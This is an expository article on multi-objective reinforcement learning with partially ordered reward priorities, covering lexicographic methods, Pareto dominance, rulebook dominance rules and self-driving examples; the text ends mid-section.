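# Partially ordered priorities among rewards in reinforcement learning

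## Several rewards at once, and the vocabulary of orders

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical signal, the reward. The agent tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. Most practical tasks have several things worth rewarding. A self-driving car should avoid collisions, keep its distance, stay in its lane and reach its destination, and few people would call these equally important. A total order ranks all such goals in a single list from most to least important, while a partial order ranks only the pairs that somebody is prepared to rank.

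### From one reward to a vector of rewards

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the car is, how fast it is going, what surrounds it), a set of actions, and for each state and action the probabilities of the next state, which depend on nothing further back in the history. Every step yields a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent aims for a large return, meaning the sum of its rewards over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones. With x₀, x₁, x₂ for successive rewards,

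return = x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …

so at γ = 0.9 three rewards of 10 make 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. Since chance plays a part, learning algorithms work with expected returns. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate action values for the best policy has an easy choice in any state: it takes the action with the largest one.

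With a single reward, policies are easy to compare because their values are single numbers. A multi-objective Markov decision process replaces the reward with a reward vector, which has one number for each objective. Each entry, called a reward component, is summed separately, so returns and action values are also vectors. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) points out that one policy's vector can be higher than another's in the first entry and lower in the second, in which case the vectors alone don't determine which policy is better.

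### What a weighted sum gives away

According to *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), the usual remedy is to turn the vector back into one number, for instance by taking a weighted sum of its components. Weighting the rewards at every step and then summing them gives the same result as weighting the returns, so the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again and the standard algorithms apply. Some researchers think a single number is always enough. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward.

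Suppose a car's reward has four components: safety (−1 for a collision), risk (−1 for a near miss), lane keeping (−1 for each line crossed) and progress (+1 for every 100 metres). At a busy junction, it can wait for a gap, which yields the vector (0, 0, 0, 3), or push in, narrowly miss one car, scrape another and drive on, which yields (−1, −1, 0, 12). With weights 5, 1, 1 and 1, waiting scores 3 and pushing in scores −5 − 1 + 12 = 6, because the extra 900 metres outweigh the collision and the near miss. Raising the safety weight to 10 makes waiting better, 3 against 1, but if pushing in gained 2,400 metres, it would score 13. Unless progress has a ceiling, enough of it will outweigh a collision whatever weight the designer chooses.

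Working systems use weights like these. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated driver earns 1.0 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision and each departure from the road. Drivers continue after a collision, so one that hits a single car and then reaches its goal gets 0.25, while one that never moves gets 0. Reaching the goal without a penalty still earns the most reward, so the weights favor the wrong behavior only when that is impossible, which is when we would most want the car to stay put.

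Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked at how common the problem was. They took nine published reward functions for driving and compared two outcomes, a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. They then worked out how much crash risk each function would tolerate, by solving for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and parking come out level:

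G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crashes)

where G is the return. For the self-play weights above, counting a crash as one collision and no arrival, this reads 0 = p − 0.75(1 − p), and p is about 0.43. Driving beats parking as soon as the odds of a clean arrival pass 43 per cent. None of the nine published functions demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashes some 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards.)

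Lenient weights can be defended on the grounds that a heavy collision penalty can teach an unskilled agent to stay still, and an agent that stays still never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start the penalty low and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The designer must still find that true value. All eight teams that described their procedure to Knox and colleagues had adjusted a linear reward by trial and error until the behaviour looked satisfactory. Part of the difficulty, according to Roijers and colleagues, is that choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find harder than choosing between actual alternatives. A designer who can't say how many metres of progress a dented door is worth may still be certain that collisions matter more than progress.

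### Pareto dominance and the kinds of order

The best-known comparison without weights is Pareto dominance. An outcome x Pareto-dominates an outcome y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every objective i and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one objective j. In the driving example:

- (0, 0, 0, 3) dominates (0, −1, 0, 3), the same trip with a near miss.
- Between (0, 0, 0, 3) and (−1, −1, 0, 12) there is no dominance either way.

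Under this comparison, progress can no longer make up for a collision, but there is no ground for rejecting the collision either, since every objective has the same standing. However, Pareto dominance keeps options that no weighted sum would select. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company with three possible sites, two of them good for one mineral each and a third with some of both. Suppose the yields are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With any positive weights that sum to 1, one of the first two sites scores at least 5 and the third scores 4. An owner with two sets of customers might well want the third site, and neither of the others dominates it.

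Pareto dominance does not account for which objectives matter more. That information is itself an order, so there are two orders, one over reward components (by importance) and one over outcomes (by how good they are). A separate rule, the dominance rule, determines the second order from the first. The same vocabulary applies to both orders.

The notation a ⪰ b means that a ranks at or above b. The relation is a preorder if it is reflexive (a ⪰ a for every a) and transitive (a ⪰ b and b ⪰ c imply a ⪰ c). If a ⪰ b holds and b ⪰ a does not, a is strictly above b. If both hold, a and b are equivalent, or tied. If neither holds, they are incomparable. A partial order is a preorder without ties between distinct items, and a total order is a partial order without incomparable pairs. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines these three kinds and a fourth, the total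 preorder, which allows ties but no incomparable pairs. The last column below counts the possible orders of each kind over four components.

| Kind | Ties allowed | Gaps allowed | Example | Number over four components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | yes | yes | Passenger safety and pedestrian safety tie. Comfort has no ranking against either. | 355 |
| Partial order | no | yes | Safety is above comfort and above lane keeping. Those two have no ranking against each other. | 219 |
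| Total preorder | yes | no | Safety is above comfort and above fuel use. Those two tie. | 75 |
| Total order | no | no | Safety is above comfort. Comfort is above fuel use. | 24 |

People easily confuse equivalent with incomparable, since in both cases neither item wins. Transitivity brings out the difference:

- Passenger safety and pedestrian safety are equivalent. If passenger safety is above progress, pedestrian safety must be above progress too.
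- Comfort and lane keeping are incomparable. Lane keeping can be above progress while comfort has no ranking against progress at all.

A tie is a judgement that somebody has made, and unlike a gap, it has consequences elsewhere in the order. The word "indifferent" is best avoided because authors use it in both senses. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to a pair in which each item ranks at or below the other, which is a tie. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, call two actions indifferent when neither dominates the other, which covers conflicts as well as ties.

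The methods already described fit the same scheme. A weighted sum gives every outcome a number, and any two numbers can be compared, so it always produces a total preorder over outcomes, including pairs that the designer never meant to compare. "At least as good on every objective" is a partial order over reward vectors but only a preorder over policies, because two different policies can have the same vector.

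### Priorities as a directed graph

A preorder over reward components can be drawn as a priority graph. Each component is a node, and from here on arrows run from higher priority to lower. Component a ranks at or above component b exactly when a path along the arrows leads from a to b. This relation is reflexive because a path may have no steps, and transitive because two paths joined end to end form a third. The graph therefore does not need an arrow for every ranking. If arrows run from safety to risk and from risk to progress, safety already ranks above progress.

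Two components are tied exactly when the graph has a route from each to the other, so that the two routes form a loop. If a designer draws safety → lane keeping → progress and later, for an unrelated reason, adds an arrow from progress to safety, all three become equally important. A graph without loops is therefore a partial order. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) notes that a graph with loops becomes a partial order once each set of tied components is merged into a single node.

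Algorithms often have to take the components one at a time, in an order given by a topological sort. This is a list of the nodes in which every parent (a node with an arrow directly into another) comes before its children. An algorithm can build the list by repeatedly picking any node with no incoming arrows, adding it to the list, and deleting it and its outgoing arrows from the graph, until no nodes are left. This works for every graph without loops, but nodes on a loop can never be deleted because they always have incoming arrows. There are often several valid lists. Each is a linear extension of the partial order, which is a total order that keeps all the existing rankings and also ranks the pairs that the partial order leaves unranked. If two adjacent components in the list are incomparable, their order is arbitrary and doesn't give either one priority.

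### The chain and the diamond

Two small graphs over four components, r1 to r4, are enough for most purposes. Abouelazm and colleagues set them side by side.

```
Chain:     r1 → r2 → r3 → r4


Diamond:          r1
                 ↙  ↘
               r2    r3
                 ↘  ↙
                  r4
```

In driving, r1 could stand for safety, r2 for risk (keeping clear of other traffic and obstacles), r3 for lane keeping and r4 for progress. Abouelazm and colleagues tested a hierarchy with this diamond at its core. The diamond ranks five of the six pairs of components, placing r1 above the other three and both r2 and r3 above r4. The chain also ranks the sixth pair, placing r2 above r3.

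That one extra ranking is a strong commitment. Suppose the car comes up behind a parked van and can either squeeze past inside its lane or cross the line and leave more room. Under the usual lexicographic reading of the chain, a lower component counts only when the higher ones are tied, so the car must always leave more room, even if it gains only a centimetre and ends up well over the line. The diamond leaves risk and lane keeping unranked. Treating them as equally important would be a different claim, and would take arrows in both directions between r2 and r3. The diamond has two topological sorts, r1, r2, r3, r4 and r1, r3, r2, r4, and the first is the chain.

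Much of this work builds on rulebooks, a formalism that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed for self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a preordered set of rules, each of which measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement. One of the paper's examples is also a diamond, with not being blocked by an obstacle at the top, obstacle clearance and lane keeping incomparable in the middle, and a short path at the bottom. The paper's conventions are the reverse of the ones used here. Its arrows run from lower priority to higher, and smaller numbers are better because they measure violations. It writes one refinement of the example as path length → clearance → lane keeping → blockage. Reading those arrows as running from higher priority to lower would put a short path above getting past the obstacle.

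The translation reverses the arrows and puts a minus sign in front of each violation. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, who also minimise, give an example with r1 above two incomparable rules, r2 and r3. One outcome has violations (1.9, 2, 2) and the other (1, 1, 1), so the second is better. As rewards these become (−1.9, −2, −2) and (−1, −1, −1), and the second is still better because its numbers are larger.

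## Total-order hierarchies: lexicographic reinforcement learning

When a priority graph is a chain, the usual way to compare two outcomes is to read down their vectors from the most important entry and stop at the first difference:

u beats v if, for some k, u₁ = v₁, …, uₖ₋₁ = vₖ₋₁ and uₖ > vₖ.

This is lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary. At the busy junction, waiting (0, 0, 0, 3) ranks above pushing in (−1, −1, 0, 12) because its safety entry is higher. The other entries don't affect this ranking, so waiting would still rank higher if pushing in gained a thousand kilometres.

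### From comparing outcomes to choosing a policy

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the best policies by repeated filtering. Write Jᵢ(π) for the expected return of policy π on objective i, and Π₀ for the set of all policies. Then, for each objective from the top down,

Πᵢ = the policies π in Πᵢ₋₁ with Jᵢ(π) ≥ (the highest Jᵢ in Πᵢ₋₁) − εᵢ.

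When every εᵢ is zero, the policies left at the end are lexicographically optimal. A lower objective is used to choose only among the policies left after all the higher ones have been applied, so it has no effect if only one policy remains.

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998), which brought the idea into reinforcement learning, already addressed this concern. Its running example is an ass midway between two plates of food. If the ass walks to one plate, somebody may steal the other, so it stays to guard both and starves. Gábor and colleagues rank eating above guarding, but they cap the value of food at the amount the ass needs to stay alive. All the policies that keep the ass alive then tie on food, and the agent can pick the one that loses the fewest plates. Without the cap, more food would always be better, and the number of plates lost would hardly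 ever affect the choice.

### One algorithm, step by step

The value-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues generalises the 1998 method. The agent keeps a table of estimated action values Qᵢ(s, a) for each objective and treats values that differ by no more than a tolerance τ as tied.

1. In state s, all actions start as candidates.
2. The agent finds the highest Q₁ among them and drops every action more than τ below it.
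3. It does the same to the survivors with Q₂, then Q₃, and so on, and picks at random from whatever is left. Occasionally it tries a random action instead, with a probability that shrinks over time.
4. It observes the reward vector and the next state s′, and moves each Qᵢ(s, a) towards rᵢ + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, a′). The maximum runs only over actions in s′ that survive the filters of the objectives above i.

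Without the restriction in step 4, the progress values would include ground the car could gain only through manoeuvres the safety filter forbids.

Suppose the car is behind a parked van, with the chain safety → risk → lane keeping → progress and τ = 0.05. The action values are invented.

| Action | Safety | Risk | Lane keeping | Progress | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past at speed | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0 | 9 | dropped on safety |
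| Swing wide | −0.02 | −0.12 | −1 | 9 | dropped on lane keeping |
| Creep past in lane | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0 | 5 | chosen |
| Wait | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0 | 2 | dropped on progress |

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under fairly standard conditions: finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The tolerance must also be positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions, on any objective, in any state (presumably counting only actions whose values differ, since a tie would make the smallest gap zero). This condition is harder to meet because, as they admit, the bound can't be worked out in advance.

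The same layered procedure works for planning, where the agent knows the transition probabilities instead of having to learn them. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) gives top priority to minimizing the largest single cost along a route, and lower priority to minimizing sums of costs. The planner solves for the top objective, keeps the actions within ε of optimal, and solves the next layer using only those. The state must include the largest cost so far, because a later cost affects the top objective only if it exceeds that one. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) studies lexicographic bandits, where there are no states and the learner repeatedly picks among a few options with unknown average rewards.

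### Why a single number cannot do the job

All of these methods keep a separate set of values for each objective. A single scalar cannot always replace them, because some lexicographic rankings of policies match no real-valued function of the policy. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can produce.

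The standard argument uses a single decision with four actions worth (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). By randomising among them, the agent can achieve any expected vector (x, y) with x and y between 0 and 1. Suppose some function f gave a higher number to the better vector in every pair.

- For each x, (x, 1) beats (x, 0), so there is a gap on the number line between f(x, 0) and f(x, 1).
- If x < x′, then (x′, 0) beats (x, 1), so the gap for x lies entirely below the gap for x′.
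- Every gap contains a rational number, and since the gaps don't overlap, each contains a different one. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so f cannot exist.

The argument depends on a continuum of policies. If only finitely many vectors can occur, a scalar can represent their order, either by numbering them from worst to best or through a weighted sum with steep enough weights. A scalar is also easier to construct if it only has to identify good actions. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, show that lexicographic problems with a tolerance can be turned into scalar ones. Their formula starts with the action value for the lowest-priority objective. For each higher-priority objective, it adds 0 if the action is within tolerance of the best and −∞ if it isn't.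 This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because −∞ is not a real number and the formula cannot rank the actions outside the tolerance, which all get the same score. The formula also depends on action values that the agent has to learn first.

Some rewards called lexicographic are not lexicographic. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to produce scientific ideas and scores each idea on nine yes-or-no criteria, five primary and four secondary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria met. Otherwise, its reward is the number met out of all nine. So an idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7, while an idea that meets all nine earns 5. With only nine yes-or-no criteria, a single number could have encoded the intended order correctly.

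### What the axioms guarantee

Decision theorists use axioms to assess whether preferences like these are reasonable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that four axioms about choices between gambles are equivalent to maximising the expected value of a single number. Three of them require the decision maker to rank every pair of gambles (completeness), to rank them transitively, and to ignore whatever two gambles have in common (independence). The fourth, continuity, requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Someone who would refuse even the smallest chance of a fatal crash in exchange for a quicker trip violates continuity. In 1954 Hausner proved that without continuity, the other three axioms lead to utilities that are vectors, compared lexicographically.

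Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: An Axiomatic Framework for Lexicographic MDPs*, extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. (The paper by Abouelazm and colleagues with the same main title is a different work.) They add an axiom of memorylessness, under which past events do not affect preferences about the future. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence t then has the form

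u(e, t) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(t),

where r(e) is a reward vector and Γ(e) is a matrix in place of the usual discount factor. The matrix is lower triangular, so the value of a lower objective may depend on what happens later to a higher one, but never the reverse.

Their main result about behaviour is that every finite problem of this kind in which the diagonal entries of Γ are below 1 has a stationary deterministic policy (one fixed action for each state) that is optimal from every starting state. The agent can find this policy by choosing greedily according to the optimal action values. Under the common alternative of maximising one reward subject to a limit on another, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

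Shakerinava and colleagues also propose a two-level model in which the agent first maximises the probability of staying safe and only then its expected reward. In that model the diagonal entry for safety equals 1, because a crash later is as bad as a crash now. The theorem therefore needs a further argument to cover safety, which is the case that motivates the paper.

### Near-ties and what tolerance costs

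The axioms concern exact comparisons, but learned values rarely tie exactly. An action value is an average over random experience or the output of a neural network, so two equally safe actions will get slightly different values, such as −0.0103 and −0.0098. A tolerance τ lets the lower objectives affect the choice when safety values are this close. If τ were zero, the car behind the van would wait, because −0.01 is the best safety value in the table, and the other three columns would have no effect.

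It also creates a problem that exact comparison does not have. Take three options with two objectives and a tolerance of 1 on the first:

A = (0, 2), B = (0.8, 1), C = (1.6, 0).

- A against B: the first entries differ by 0.8, which counts as a tie, and A wins on the second.
- B against C: another difference of 0.8, and B wins on the second.
- A against C: the difference is 1.6, so C wins on the first.

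So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this way of comparing in 1969 and called it a lexicographic semiorder. He offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked much alike, but the better chance when comparing the first and last.

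The algorithm of Skalse and colleagues avoids the cycle because it compares each option with the best one available instead of comparing options in pairs. When all three options are available, the best first entry is 1.6, so the filter keeps everything from 0.6 up. That removes A, and B then beats C on the second objective. When only A and B are available, the filter keeps both, and A wins. Removing C, which the agent would not have chosen, therefore switches the choice from B to A. For a car, a new manoeuvre it never uses can change which of the old ones it picks.

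A fixed cap, like the one on the ass's food, has neither defect. If the first objective is capped at 0.8, B and C tie on it and A scores lower, so B beats C and both beat A, whatever other options are available. But the designer must know in advance how much is enough. Skalse and colleagues see it as an advantage of their approach that a designer can ask for as much safety as possible without knowing what level is attainable. A relative tolerance keeps that advantage but makes choices depend on which other options are available.

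Losses also build up over time, because the agent may use its tolerance in every state it visits. Skalse and colleagues show that the eventual loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 10τ at γ = 0.9 and 100τ at γ = 0.99. They give the same bound for the second objective but none for lower-priority ones.

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) includes slack in the problem definition, which is the amount of a higher-priority objective that the agent may give up to improve a lower one. The order of objectives can also depend on the state. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib tested the model on a semi-autonomous car whose driver cares about travel time and the effort of driving by hand. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein) extends the model to agents that cannot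 fully observe the state. The planning algorithm converges to the intended policy if the slack is small enough. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024), slack that small is generally too restrictive to express what users want.

### The Bellman equation stops holding

Q-learning, the standard way to learn action values, relies on the Bellman optimality equation:

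Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ].

The equation holds because an agent that reaches s′ will take the action with the highest value there. If the agent may accept less value for the sake of a lower-priority objective, the equation is based on an action that the agent might not take.

Suppose a goal worth 10 is three steps away and γ = 0.9. Going straight there is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Waiting one step first is worth 7.29, so with a tolerance of 1, waiting is acceptable. If the route has a small penalty on the second objective and waiting has none, the agent waits. Its state and values are then unchanged, so it keeps waiting and never reaches the goal. It loses the full 8.1, although each decision appeared to lose only 0.81. This loss is within the bound of 10. Cutting the tolerance to 0.1 would make the agent go to the goal, but it would then consider the second objective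 only when doing so barely reduced the value of the first.

Tercan and Prabhu found this kind of failure in an ordinary maze, where the agent's first priority is to reach the exit and its second is to avoid bad tiles. They studied methods that use a fixed threshold and methods that use slack. With a fixed threshold and discounting, only the last step into the exit reaches the threshold. Without discounting, every action that leaves the exit reachable has full value, so the agent has no reason to go to the exit. If the threshold or slack is the same in all states, the agent either ignores the bad tiles or may fail to reach the exit.

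This is consistent with the Bellman equation that Gábor and colleagues proved for their capped problem, because they apply the cap at every step of the calculation, while Tercan and Prabhu want to cap the return as a whole. Capping at every step gives a lower bound on the capped return, and Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that it may lose the best solution to the original problem.

### Adjusting the policy directly

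One way around the problem is to adjust the policy's parameters directly, without optimal action values, by following the gradient, the direction in which an objective improves fastest. Skalse and colleagues' version improves each objective while penalising any fall in the higher ones, and it learns lower objectives more slowly so that the higher ones settle first. It has the same convergence guarantees as whichever single-objective method it builds on. In a simulated intersection with dense traffic, however, every algorithm they tested collided about as often as a random driver, and some still learned to reach the destination more often. With safety at the top of the hierarchy, this looks more like the failure the hierarchy was supposed to prevent than the graceful failure they describe.

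Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the gradient of the current objective until it makes a sufficiently small angle with the gradient of each higher-priority objective. Making it perpendicular to those gradients isn't enough, because on a curved surface even a small perpendicular step can lower a higher-priority objective. In the maze with the exit as top priority, where the older methods failed, their method found policies that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time, but only in 4 of 10 training runs.

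Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LPPG-RL*, return to the perpendicular limit. At each update, their method looks for the direction d closest to the gradient of the lowest objective, subject to gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for the gradient gᵢ of every objective above it. Their projection routine takes about 0.9 milliseconds on a small problem, while general-purpose solvers take 18 or more, but this advantage disappears at around 100 goals. To stop low priorities from stalling training, each update uses only the top N objectives, with N drawn at random. The paper also proves convergence, but only for step sizes up to 2gᵢ · d/(Lᵢ‖d‖²), where Lᵢ measures how sharply objective i curves. When objectives conflict, d is usually perpendicular to some gᵢ, which makes the largest permitted step zero.

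The experiments use a point moving on a flat map. It must stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order. These are average returns after a million steps:

| Method | Stay in bounds | Avoid obstacle | Reach goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 100 | −19 (failed) | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues, policy-gradient version | 100 | −20 (failed) | 740 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 98 | 0 | 427 |

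The two older methods reach the goal faster by cutting through the obstacle. Most people would prefer the third policy, but a strict lexicographic comparison of these averages would rank it last, because its average of 98 is less than 100. Qiu and colleagues rank it first because they use a threshold, counting each objective as either completed or not.

### Ranking what nobody has grounds to rank

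Tolerance relaxes the comparisons within a chain, but the order of the objectives stays total. A designer whose priorities form the diamond must still pick one of its two chains. Ranking lane keeping above risk is no more neutral than the reverse, because the car behind the van would then give up a metre of room to avoid touching the line. With five objectives that are all unranked relative to each other, there are 120 chains to choose from.

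Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of such a choice in a second experiment. They placed two identical goals symmetrically behind the obstacle and trained agents with each order. The agent went around the left side of the obstacle when the green goal ranked higher and around the right when the red goal did. The average return for the higher-ranked goal was about 590 under both orders, while the return for the lower-ranked goal was 459 under one order and 426 under the other.

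## How a priority graph ranks outcomes

A designer who leaves clearance and lane keeping unranked still needs the car to compare outcomes. Reading down a list won't work, because the diamond has two components in second place. Censi and colleagues define a comparison for rulebooks that needs no list. Restated for rewards, where larger numbers are better, it is:

x ⪰ y if, for every component i with xᵢ < yᵢ, some component j strictly above i has xⱼ > yⱼ.

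The dominance rule requires that wherever outcome x does worse than outcome y, x does better on something more important. One gain can make up for any number of losses below it in the priority graph, regardless of their sizes.

Waiting at the busy junction yields (0, 0, 0, 3), and pushing in yields (−1, −1, 0, 12). Under the diamond, waiting does worse only on progress, and its better safety makes up for that. Pushing in does worse on safety, and no component lies above safety to make up for it. Waiting is therefore strictly better, as it is under the chain.

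The diamond and the chain rank the options at the parked van differently. Suppose two ways past it are equally safe, but one leaves more room and does worse on lane keeping, while the other stays in its lane and does worse on risk. In the diamond they are incomparable, because neither has a gain on a higher-priority reward to make up for its loss. Progress can't decide between them because it ranks below both lane keeping and risk.

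### A shorter test

Mindolin and Chomicki's paper on database search, *Preference Elicitation in Prioritized Skyline Queries*, proves that a shorter test gives the same answer as going through every loss.

1. Cross out the components on which the two outcomes are equal.
2. Among the rest, find the topmost differences, meaning the components that have none of the others above them.
3. If x is better on all the topmost differences, x is strictly better. If y is better on all of them, y is strictly better. If each is better on some, the outcomes are incomparable.

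The two tests agree. An outcome with a loss on a topmost difference fails the dominance rule, because there is no gain above that loss. Now suppose x is better on every topmost difference but worse on some lower component. If we keep moving up from that component to higher ones on which the outcomes differ, we eventually reach a topmost difference. Since x is better there, that gain makes up for the loss.

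Two outcomes tie only if their reward vectors are identical, because if they differ, at least one difference is topmost. A component above all the others determines the ranking of every pair that differs on it. Safety is that component in the diamond, so two outcomes can be unranked only if they are equally safe. If the safety reward only counts collisions, most outcomes of ordinary driving are equally safe.

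### Why the ranking has no cycles

The dominance rule is transitive, so its pairwise comparisons can't form cycles, unlike those of lexicographic comparison with tolerances. Suppose x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z, and x is worse than z on some component i. To show that x ⪰ z, we need a component above i on which x is better than z. Since xᵢ < zᵢ, either x is worse than y on i, in which case the argument starts at step 1 below, or y is worse than z on i, in which case it starts at step 2.

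1. Here x is worse than y. Because x ⪰ y, there is a higher component on which x is better than y. Move there. If y is at least as good as z on it, x is better than z and the search is over. If not, go to step 2.
2. Here y is worse than z. Because y ⪰ z, there is a higher component on which y is better than z. Move there. If x is at least as good as y on it, x is better than z and the search is over. If not, go to step 1.

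Every move goes strictly upwards, so the search never returns to a component it has left. The number of components is finite, so the search must end, and it can end only at a component on which x is better than z.

The proof would fail if tied components could make up for each other. With two tied components, (1, 0) would rank at or above (0, 2), because its gain on the first would make up for its loss on the second. Likewise, (0, 2) would rank at or above (2, 1). But (1, 0) is worse than (2, 1) on both components.

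Since only strict rankings count, a tie between two components has the same effect on outcomes as a gap, provided that all the strict rankings are the same. If passenger safety and pedestrian safety tie, an outcome that is better for passengers and worse for pedestrians is incomparable with its opposite, just as if nobody had compared the two. The tie matters only through the rankings it forces elsewhere in the graph. (Censi and colleagues also let designers merge tied rules into one score, but that is a separate step and adds new rankings.)

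### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the rule with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. The obstacle blocks trajectory a. Trajectory b stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle. Trajectories c and d cross the lane boundary and keep a proper distance. The paths get longer from a to d. In the table, 0 means no violation and −1 means a violation. The lengths are invented, since only their order matters.

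| Trajectory | Blockage | Clearance | Lane keeping | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| b | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| d | 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The priority graph is their diamond, with blockage at the top and length at the bottom. There are six pairs to compare.

- **b, c and d against a:** Each differs from a on blockage, which lies above everything else, and a is worse on it. All three are strictly better than a.
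- **c against d:** They differ only on length, and c is shorter, so c is strictly better.
- **b against c:** The topmost differences are clearance, where c is better, and lane keeping, where b is better. They are incomparable, and it doesn't help b that its path is shorter.
- **b against d:** The same two components differ in the same way, so these are incomparable too.

That leaves b and c as the non-dominated trajectories. They are not tied. If they were, b would be better than d, as c is, but it isn't.

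Changing the graph changes which trajectories remain:

| Priority graph | Ranking of trajectories | Non-dominated |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | c above d, no other pair ranked | a, b, c |
| Diamond | b above a, c above d, d above a | b, c |
| Blockage → clearance → lane keeping → length | c, d, b, a | c |
| Blockage → lane keeping → clearance → length | b, c, d, a | b |

Without arrows, the blocked trajectory a is not eliminated, because it is the shortest. A single arrow from blockage to length is enough to eliminate it, because b then beats a. The diamond's other arrows matter when the options change, for example if the lane is too narrow for b. With only the single arrow, a is then no longer eliminated, because c does worse than a on lane keeping and no reward ranks above lane keeping. The diamond ranks blockage above lane keeping, so c still beats a.

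Censi and colleagues tested both chains in the planner of a research car, a Renault Zoe, that had to overtake a stationary vehicle. This time they measured clearance as the shortfall from a required distance instead of a yes or no. With lane keeping ranked higher, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. With clearance ranked higher, it crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room.

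They regard the unranked pair in the diamond as leaving the car's builder free to decide details that the designer doesn't care about. A designer may also leave a pair unranked because they think the right ranking depends on the situation, or because two authorities disagree about it. In those cases, the designer may not be content with whichever trajectory the builder picks.

With finitely many options, at least one is always non-dominated. If we start with any option and keep moving to a strictly better one, transitivity prevents us from returning to an earlier option, so we must eventually stop at one that no other option beats. This holds even if every option is terrible. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the notion of an infeasible outcome, because a car that can't avoid a crash must still choose the least bad outcome.

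### Lexicographic order and Pareto dominance as special cases

In a chain, every pair of components is ranked, so two different reward vectors have exactly one topmost difference, the highest-priority component on which they differ. The outcome that is better on that component ranks higher. This ranking is lexicographic order.

In a graph without arrows, no component lies above any other, so a gain on one component cannot make up for a loss on another. Then x ⪰ y holds exactly when x is at least as good as y on every component. If x is also better on at least one component, x is strictly better than y, which is Pareto dominance.

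Most priority graphs lie between these extremes. Adding an arrow that creates no loop can only add ways to make up for a loss, so options that were already dominated stay dominated. Mindolin and Chomicki prove this for their class of graphs and give it as a reason for using priorities in database search, where Pareto dominance alone can return too many results.

Like strict lexicographic order, the dominance rule treats even a millimetre as a difference. In the diamond, the bottom component, length, matters only when both middle components, clearance and lane keeping, tie exactly. This almost never happens if clearance and lane keeping vary continuously. If they also vary independently, about half of the pairs that tie on blockage will be incomparable, and length will decide almost none. A chain would rank the incomparable pairs, though a difference of a millimetre might determine the order.

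### What all the chains agree on

The special cases fit into a general result. For a priority graph without ties,

x ⪰ y under the graph exactly when x ⪰ y lexicographically under every linear extension of the graph.

The linear extensions of the graph are the chains that keep all its rankings. If x and y have identical vectors, both sides hold, so suppose they differ.

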